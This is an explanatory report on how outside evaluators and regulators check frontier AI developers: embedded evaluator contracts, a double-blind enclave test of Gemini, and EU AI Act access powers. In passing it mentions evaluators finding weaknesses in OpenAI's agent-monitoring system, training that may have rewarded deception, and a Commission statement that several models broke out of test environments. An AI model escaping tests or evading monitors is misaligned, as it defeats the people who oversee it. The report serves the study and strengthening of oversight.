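A simple calculation shows how much missing records can matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that training rewarded deception. If it did, an evaluator with all the records would discover this 80 per cent of the time, and one with half of them 40 per cent of the time. Suppose also that neither would raise a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a clean report based on all the records should lower the reader's estimate to about 5 per cent. A clean report based on half of them should lower it only to about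 13 per cent, so a reader who doesn't know that half were missing will be too confident that training didn't reward deception.

The real situation could be worse, because a developer may be more likely to withhold records when they contain something bad. Suppose it withholds half the records in 60 per cent of the cases where training rewarded deception, but in only 20 per cent of the cases where it didn't. After a clean report on the remaining half, the reader should put the chance that training rewarded deception at about 31 per cent, which is higher than before the evaluation. These numbers are invented, but they show why the right to disclose a refusal matters. Without that right, a developer could gain credibility by withholding the records that would have damaged it.

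Apollo usually can't check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

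Apollo Research has argued elsewhere that an independent party can review sensitive internal material and publish only its conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without revealing the developer's secrets. That is a good reason to accept some redactions. But readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, so they need to know how much the evaluator saw and whether it could speak freely.

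OpenAI's first embedded evaluators had less freedom. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI, in a pilot separate from their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The Reuters story *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, carried by CNA, reports that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

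The evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. OpenAI later said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a full 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more openness in future evaluations. The pilot may have helped OpenAI a great deal, but an outside reader of the summary cannot tell how much is missing. Apollo and Transluce obtained better terms in November, at least on this point.

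### The October talks on editorial control

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what evaluators could publish between the September pledges and the November agreements. Both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

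The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second precaution would limit what Apollo Research sees as a major advantage of outside evaluators, that they can gather expertise in one organisation and apply it across several developers. Applying the rule only to individual staff would preserve some of that advantage, but few people can do this work.

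Anthropic told Reuters that the reports of significant control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Readers have the least reason to trust an evaluator with no track record, and letting Anthropic approve that evaluator's reports gives them even less reason to trust it.

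OpenAI replied that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot with METR and Redwood that summer was evidently an exception.

A right to redact is weaker than a right to approve a whole report, because the developer can't use it to rewrite a conclusion. The difference is smaller if "confidential" covers everything that is not already public, as it does in Transluce's agreement. Nearly all the evidence an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, which is why evaluators work inside the company. A contract could limit the definition to material whose release would cause a specific harm, and require the developer to state that harm for each redaction.

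The evaluators had some public support in these talks. In September they published a letter calling for broad access, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

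Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed his account. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising their contracts.

The two accounts may partly overlap, since an employee who gave an evaluator a confidential document could have broken a company rule while helping with a safety check. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the three shared and with whom, but the dismissals could make evaluation harder either way. Evaluators often learn that a record exists because an employee mentions it, and employees who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs may be careful about what they mention. The list of authorised employees in Apollo's agreement gives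 those on it a safe way to talk, though everyone else could reasonably take it as a warning.

### Anthropic, Faculty and Accenture

In mid-September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The evaluators were to have employee-like access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, but Anthropic said it was still working out what they could see and how they would report. It is unclear whether Faculty counts as one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic wants to approve.

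The main objection is that Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to encourage large companies to use Anthropic's tools. A report that found serious flaws in Claude could make those tools harder to sell. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic did not reply and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not address the potential conflict.

American securities regulations set a much stricter rule for financial auditors. An accounting firm is not independent if it has a direct business relationship with a company it audits, other than as an ordinary customer. Accenture would probably fail that test. But a large consulting firm can survive losing one business partner more easily than a small nonprofit can, and Faculty could work separately from the people who promote Claude. Accenture could make the case for its independence more convincing by publishing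 how much it earns from the partnership and who decides what Faculty's staff are paid.

In October Anthropic was also talking to evaluators it had worked with before, but it had not announced an agreement to embed any of them.

### Money and personal ties

METR refuses payment, but this removes only part of the conflict of interest. It has acknowledged that free use of AI companies' products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It works from a research centre that also hosts some AI developers' staff. For one evaluation, it disclosed that people directly involved had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

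Transluce likewise takes no payment for its pilot, but depends on OpenAI for computing power and a place to work. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible better offer still gives it a reason not to offend OpenAI.

Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed nuclear safety as well as AI, said that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A rule against any past connection could exclude most of the people who understand the systems.

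The bigger difficulty is that evaluators need the developers more than the developers need any particular evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks companies can almost dictate terms and that only a legal requirement would change this. A common fund, with an independent body to choose the evaluators, would meet the AAL-3 requirement that someone other than the developer pays, and stop a company from punishing a critical report by hiring someone else next time. It would not by itself give evaluators access, since the developer would still control that.

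### How the agreements measure up to AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. An evaluator that adopts it answers a list of questions about the conditions it worked under and its conflicts of interest. The standard also states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

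SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, used AEF-1 to describe its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the five business days OpenAI had agreed to, but got four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

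The embedded agreements give evaluators more time. Apollo's four months amount to more than 80 business days, and Transluce's six weeks to nearly 30 before subtracting public holidays. The summer pilot by METR and Redwood lasted 16 business days at most. Neither METR's nor Goodfire's new assessment has a published length.

Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document its conditions in its final report, and Apollo has the rights it would need to do the same. METR and Redwood could not have given a complete public account of their summer pilot, because they could not independently disclose the redactions. Faculty's disclosure would have to address Accenture's commercial partnership, which the original announcements left out.

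But an evaluator can follow the disclosure rules and still have poor access. SecureBio reported candidly on a test that took a fifth of the recommended time, and OpenAI faced no consequences. Apollo could have four times the recommended period and still reach no conclusion if its records cover only one training run. The standard is most useful for comparing evaluations, since a customer can see that one team had four days and another had four months. Transluce has a stake in the standard's success because its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the forum.

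No report from any of the four November agreements appeared to have been published by early December 2026. Transluce's pilot should end around mid-January, and Apollo has not set a date for its reports. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. It would cover how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae, but they have not yet agreed on the terms.

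## A test in which neither side saw the other's secrets

An evaluator who tests a closed model through the developer's interface reveals the test questions to the developer. If the developer instead hands over the weights so the evaluator can run the model privately, it gives up its most valuable secret. In August 2026, Google DeepMind, AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined (a nonprofit that writes privacy software) and MLCommons (a consortium that runs AI benchmarks) reported a test that aimed to avoid both problems. They put hidden questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to look into.

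### How test questions leak

A developer that has an evaluator's questions in its logs might train a model on them, either deliberately or by accident if the logs end up in a later training set. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 10 per cent of a large set of questions, and half the set leaks. If training teaches the model to refuse the leaked questions and nothing else, the measured failure rate will fall to 5 per cent, but criminals who ask new questions will still get dangerous answers 10 per cent of the time.

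*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the joint technical report on the Gemini test, cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of 31 models. A leaked test also has to be replaced sooner, which is expensive if specialists in biological weapons have to write the new questions.

Developers usually protect an evaluator's questions by promising not to log them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's own account, says that such promises and contracts have long kept outside questions confidential. But an evaluator can't easily check that these promises are kept, and an honest company can still leak data by mistake.

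An evaluator could keep its benchmark secret if the developer handed over the model's weights, as it can with open-weight models. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

### Enclaves and attestation

Chipmakers developed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. Such a company could read a customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results.

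To prevent the first, the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who opened the machine and copied its memory would get only scrambled data. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

Hardware attestation deals with the second. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. It also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip then signs the list of hashes.

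A hash shows that a particular program is running but not what the program does. The design therefore relies on public source code that produces an identical program every time somebody builds it. An evaluator can read the code, build it, work out the expected hash and compare it with the signed one. The evaluator also sends a random number for the chip to include in its answer, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The evaluator sends secrets only if everything matches.

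The same method can protect two users of an enclave from each other. Trask and colleagues explain this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs who is richer and deletes everything. Each checks that the enclave is running this program, then submits their balance.

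An AI test is harder because the programs themselves may be secret. Google doesn't want to show outsiders all the code that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide how it analyses the answers. The proposed solution is to let each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. This is much like managed access in chemical weapons inspections.

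### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
4. If necessary, each uploads a fake version of its secret material, so that the other can write code that works with the real thing.
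5. Both upload their real material and their code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The test ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100. Singapore's institute separately tested the same model with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

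AVERI encrypted its questions, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which its staff then graded. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers in either test. MINT Research says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report containing written findings and some small-scale figures, and that nobody published a safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free use of AI models from Google DeepMind and several other companies.

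Hiding the answers makes sense, because an answer often reveals the question. But without them, Google could not check AVERI's grading and would struggle to fix a flaw it couldn't see. An evaluator could address this by giving the developer a few of the questions that caused failures and keeping the rest secret for the next test.

### What each party had to trust

Google had to trust AVERI to grade the answers fairly. It also had to be confident that the evaluators' code could not extract the weights, though it could check this by reviewing the code before approving it.

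Everyone had to trust the chipmakers, because they vouch for the chips' signatures and keep some of the lowest-level software closed. An enclave's protection fails if a chipmaker and the cloud company collude, or if the secret numbers in the chips leak. Ordinary programming mistakes can also undermine it. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in a different enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

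The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the design intends. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three reasons for this:

- Some of the code that runs Gemini uses Google's own components. Replacing these with public ones would have taken too much engineering, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system. Its source code is public, but each build also uses private signing keys.
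- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google therefore supplied the model, the computers and part of the proof that it could not read the questions. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but that is true only if Google's uninspected code and its attestation service work as described. Google would have risked a scandal for very little gain by cheating in this pilot, so the weakness probably made no difference to the outcome. It would matter more to a government testing models with classified questions about cyberattacks, one of the uses Google DeepMind has in mind.

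### What changed after the 2024 trial

OpenMined had tried the idea two years earlier with Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which involved no secrets from either side.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model standing in for one of Anthropic's | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret |
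| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unused questions from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| Code | Open to both sides | Partly hidden, with some of Google's code beyond inspection |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the attestation | Services run by Microsoft and Nvidia | Services run by Google |

The 2026 test was a much more serious trial of the method because Google's lawyers and security staff had to accept the risk to a real product. But under the earlier arrangement, an evaluator would have had less need to trust the company it was testing, because Anthropic did not own the computers or check the attestation. Google could get the same benefit by running a future test on another company's cloud, if it were willing to send its weights there.

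### The cost in computing and in staff time

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing required at less than 5 per cent, a figure from Nvidia's measurements of the H100 in 2023 rather than from the Gemini test. They consider computing a smaller obstacle than the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

The final session of the 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4 per cent of the session. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though all the material was public. OpenMined and its partners want attestation to become as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. That would make the checks quicker, but developers would probably still want their lawyers to review the contract.

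Deeper access requires more computing. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, has shown that auditors can study a model's internal states inside an enclave without being able to take the weights. It measured overheads of 33 to 38 per cent for this kind of work, according to Tinfoil (2026), a company whose enclave software it used. Even that seems modest for much better evidence than the answers alone provide.

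Model size is a bigger problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 H100s. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes an earlier prototype, noted that enclaves of this type did not yet work across several graphics processors. The team behind the 2024 trial also warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal secrets about a model's design.

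Google DeepMind calls its model "frontier class", but it was the cheapest member of a family that was more than a year old by the time of the test. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model like GPT-6 Astra, where the stakes for both sides would be much higher.

### What the design can verify

If an enclave worked as intended, an evaluator could verify how a specified model answered questions its developer had never seen. The enclave could record a hash of the weights so everyone could later agree on which model was tested. If the parties published the score, customers would have good reason to believe the developer had not prepared the model for those particular questions.

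The score might still be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it is "very difficult" to ensure that test results reveal much outside the test's specific settings. Hiding the questions also does not address evaluation awareness.

The test also provides no evidence about how Google trained the model. A related project might help. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, outsiders queried a private training dataset belonging to EleutherAI, a research group, without seeing the data. A developer could allow similar queries on its own data, but an evaluator would still need proof that the developer had trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

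Claims about internal use are further out of reach, because an enclave holds only what the parties put into it.

### Whether customers get the tested model

Google uploaded the weights, and AVERI could not look at them. Trask and colleagues describe no check that these were the weights Google's customers use. An evaluator could use non-secret questions to make the statistical comparison proposed for AAL-2 audits, but this might miss a small, important difference, such as extra training on one dangerous subject.

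Attestation could close this gap if the developer also used it for the public service. After a test, the enclave would publish signed hashes of the weights and everything else that affects the answers, including safety filters and standing instructions. The developer would serve customers from attested hardware, and each customer's device would check that the hashes matched before sending a question. Every update would change the hashes, so customers could tell that they were no longer using the tested version.

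Part of this already exists. Since November 2025 Google has run some Gemini models on attested hardware that a user's device checks before it connects, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025). Google built the system to protect users' data, and its servers check one another's software against reference values that Google keeps internally. To use it for verification, outsiders would need a public value that identified the model an evaluator had tested. Even then, customers could check only the servers they connected to, and the developer could run a different version for everyone else.

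### Consent at a lower price

A double-blind test requires the developer's cooperation. Google had to upload the weights and approve the evaluators' code, and it could have stopped the test by refusing to do either. Nobody could have used the enclave to examine a Gemini model that Google chose not to submit.

The enclave reduces the risk a developer takes by agreeing to an evaluation. Protecting the weights is one of the best reasons for keeping evaluators out, but it is a much weaker reason if the weights never leave the developer's control. A developer could still object to the legal work, or to running its largest models on hardware that isn't ready for them. The hardware objection should weaken as enclaves improve, and a company that still refused might find it harder to persuade customers that it was only protecting its secrets.

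## What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine an AI developer that refuses to let it examine a model. This power comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act. On paper, the Act lets the Commission examine a model more deeply than OpenAI has publicly said its embedded evaluators can. But it gives the Commission little access to the developer's staff and none to its offices.

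### Whom the rules cover

The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Any company that puts such a model on the EU market must document how it built the model and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

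These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. They include Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model at the centre of the British dispute over Google's promises.

### Documents first, then the model

Four articles of the Act set out the Commission's main powers. Article 91 lets it demand the documents a developer must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* reproduces the wording, which seems broad enough to cover training logs and unpublished test results.

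Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk across the EU. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows it to fine the developer.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert is one of the grounds on which the Commission can evaluate a model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work. The panel can't demand anything from a developer directly, and the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert.

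### A demand from start to finish

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion claims that its new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and the Commission doubts it. The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Article 92*, the official online text, and the more detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It would go roughly like this:

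1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may start with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission sends a request for documents and information, stating its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The rules set no minimum deadline, but the developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons.
3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can then evaluate the model.
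4. The Commission adopts a decision specifying which parts of the model it wants to examine, by what technical means and by when. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The developer can object that an expert is not independent or competent, but it has no veto.
5. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
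6. The Commission can fine the developer if the refusal was intentional or negligent. The maximum is 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of €20 billion is €600 million, so that is the limit here.
7. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. It could also challenge the decision demanding access, but going to court would not automatically suspend either decision.

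The €15 million alternative matters only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. For the developer in this example, €600 million is about eleven days' turnover. A company about to release a very profitable model might accept a fine of that size if it risked nothing else.

The threat to the model's sales is probably more important. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model as the most extreme measures under Article 93. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. To do this, it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

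A refusal could still delay some remedies. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Blocking the evaluation makes this condition harder to meet.

### Weights, staff and internal models

The Commission can probably get access to a model's weights. Article 92 mentions programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means", but not weights. The implementing rules add the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during use. They also allow for all the access that the developer's own employees have. A developer could argue in court that these rules go beyond the Act, but that argument looks weak given the phrase about further technical means. The Commission might not receive a copy of the weights,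 however, and might have to work on the developer's computers.

The rules also let the Commission make a developer turn off logging of the Commission's tests, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This addresses the same problem as Google's enclave test, but through a legal order instead of encryption. The Commission would still have to trust the developer to obey, or find a way to check that it had.

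In a case about a model, the Commission has no express power to enter offices or question individual employees. It can send questions to the company, which then decides who prepares the answers. METR and Redwood's investigators learned much from talking to OpenAI's researchers, and the Commission might miss similar information unless the developer offered interviews or a whistleblower came forward. The rules for models also do not expressly allow the Commission to order a developer to preserve its logs, which matters because some of OpenAI's records disappeared when it reset its systems.

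The largest uncertainty is whether the rules cover models that a company uses only internally. The Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes a passage in the Act's preamble that excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. The preamble also excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps staff with research might therefore fall outside the rules.

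Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48. This helps with the early history of a model that its developer eventually releases, but less with a model that its developer never intends to release. The Commission could ask which internal models were used to help train or monitor a released model, but it would have to show that it needed the answer to assess compliance. It therefore has no clear right to verify a claim that no stronger model is being used internally without supervision.

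### How other EU inspectors work

The EU lets the AI Office enter premises in cases about AI systems, but not in cases about models. An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, while the model is the part that generates its answers. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments published on EUR-Lex and in force since 27 July 2026, gave the office this power over systems that a developer builds on its own models. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared an earlier draft's inspection powers to those in competition law.

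| Power | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems under the AI Office | Competition law | Digital Services Act, for large online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | Not stated | Yes, in the EU | Yes, and private homes with a court's approval | Yes |
| Question staff during an inspection | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the technology | Source code and, under the implementing rules, weights and infrastructure | Access to systems and explanations of them | Business records in any form | Algorithms, data and IT systems |
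| Protect evidence | No express power to order preservation | Seals and orders to keep records | Seals | Seals and orders to keep records |
| Maximum fine for refusing | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover |
| Maximum daily penalty | None in Article 101 | 5% of average daily turnover | 5% of average daily turnover | 5% of average daily turnover |

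The Commission's powers over AI models are strongest on technical access and weakest on access to offices and staff. That weakness can matter because officials who only receive documents by email would find it much harder to detect deleted evidence. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances, an American company, €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an on-site competition inspection.

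The AI Act's maximum fines give companies less reason to refuse access than those in competition law. A company suspected of running a cartel could be fined up to 10 per cent of turnover for the cartel but only 1 per cent for obstructing the inspectors, so it may be tempted to obstruct them. Under the AI Act's rules for models, the maximum is 3 per cent both for refusing access and for breaking the underlying rules, so refusing is not obviously cheaper.

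Daily penalties are better than a single fine at ending a long refusal. Under competition law, the developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €200 million and then about €2.7 million a day, for a total of more than €600 million after about five months. The implementing rules for models mention periodic penalties when setting time limits for enforcement, but Article 101 provides only for fines. The Commission could presumably impose another fine if the refusal continued, but it would need a new decision.

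The AI Office might use an inspection of a chatbot to learn about the model behind it. The law allows it to use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act, including enforcing the rules on models. But it would need a genuine reason to inspect the chatbot, and the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Office can also enter premises only if they are in the EU, and the largest American developers do much of their training elsewhere.

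### What the code of practice asks

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test those models, but not to use outside evaluators. The expectation that they do so comes from the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators.

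Under that chapter, a signatory must have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, suitable security precautions and an agreement to protect confidential information. The signatory must give them adequate access, which might include the model's internal states, its chain of thought and a version with as few safeguards as possible. It must also give them adequate information, computing power and time. The guide for most evaluations is 20 business days. The signatory can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without their permission.

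A signatory can go without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when its model is similar to or safer than another that has already been fully assessed. This is sensible for minor updates, though the developer makes the comparison itself. The second is when the developer has looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This second exception could become important because there are few evaluators and the developer's own terms may deter some of them.

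The code also provides for testing after release. Unless a model is similarly safe or safer, a suitable number of independent evaluators should get free access to its most capable released version, including its chain of thought, and to a version with minimal safeguards. The developer promises not to sue them or suspend their accounts over this testing, as long as they follow rules on matters such as privacy and the disclosure of flaws. This gives those evaluators something close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but the developer sets the criteria for choosing them.

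SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, far fewer than the 20 that the code gives as a guide. The Commission has good reason to ask about this, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the code, since the figure is not a strict minimum and other evaluators may have had longer.

### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it issued requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Virkkunen confirmed the requests to the news site but did not name the recipients.

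Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers about safety, security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies about safety from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese.

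The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. In cases about AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, has no separate category for simple requests, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. A company that ignored one would be taking a serious risk, but it could argue in court that the title led it to think the reply was voluntary.

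In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control, after several models had broken out of test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure environments to test such models itself. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with evaluations. By early December the Commission had apparently not announced any evaluation under Article 92 or fine under Article 101, so its more intrusive powers remained untested.

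### Does the Commission have the capacity?

A right of access is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know what to look for. Before its powers took effect, the Commission depended on developers offering access. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to the Mythos model. UK AISI had already tested Mythos, though it had no power to compel anyone.

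The new test environments and outside experts should help. The Digital Omnibus also requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process.

Finding experts may be difficult too. When assessing their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous twelve months. Apollo Research and Transluce, for example, have agreements with OpenAI. These agreements don't automatically rule them out, but the evaluators with the most experience inside developers are likely to have the most ties for the Commission to consider. The Commission can instead appoint members of its scientific panel directly, though they may have less experience with unreleased models.

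Enforcement can also be slow. The Commission opened a case against X, Elon Musk's social network, under the Digital Services Act in December 2023. It fined X €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. An AI case that took as long would outlast several generations of models. The Commission could act sooner by ordering urgent measures, but it would first need enough evidence to justify them.

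### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers worry that a regulator with access to their models could leak their secrets. The implementing rules require outside experts to keep information confidential and maintain suitable security. If the Commission wants to disclose something a developer considers secret, the developer can object, but the Commission makes the final decision. That authority is a major difference from OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators. However, the rules do not require the Commission to publish evaluation results.

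A company accused of breaking the Act also has a right to see the evidence, which might include a rival's documents. The rules therefore normally limit the unredacted file to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not share it with the company.

The weights are harder to protect. The Decoder reported that the Commission's spokesman gave no details when journalists asked how it would secure its access to advanced models. Testing on the developer's own computers would avoid creating another copy that could be stolen. But if the developer turns off its logs to keep the tests confidential, it may find it harder to notice a theft. It could reduce this risk by limiting how much data can leave the machine, without recording what the evaluators ask.

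### Developers outside the EU

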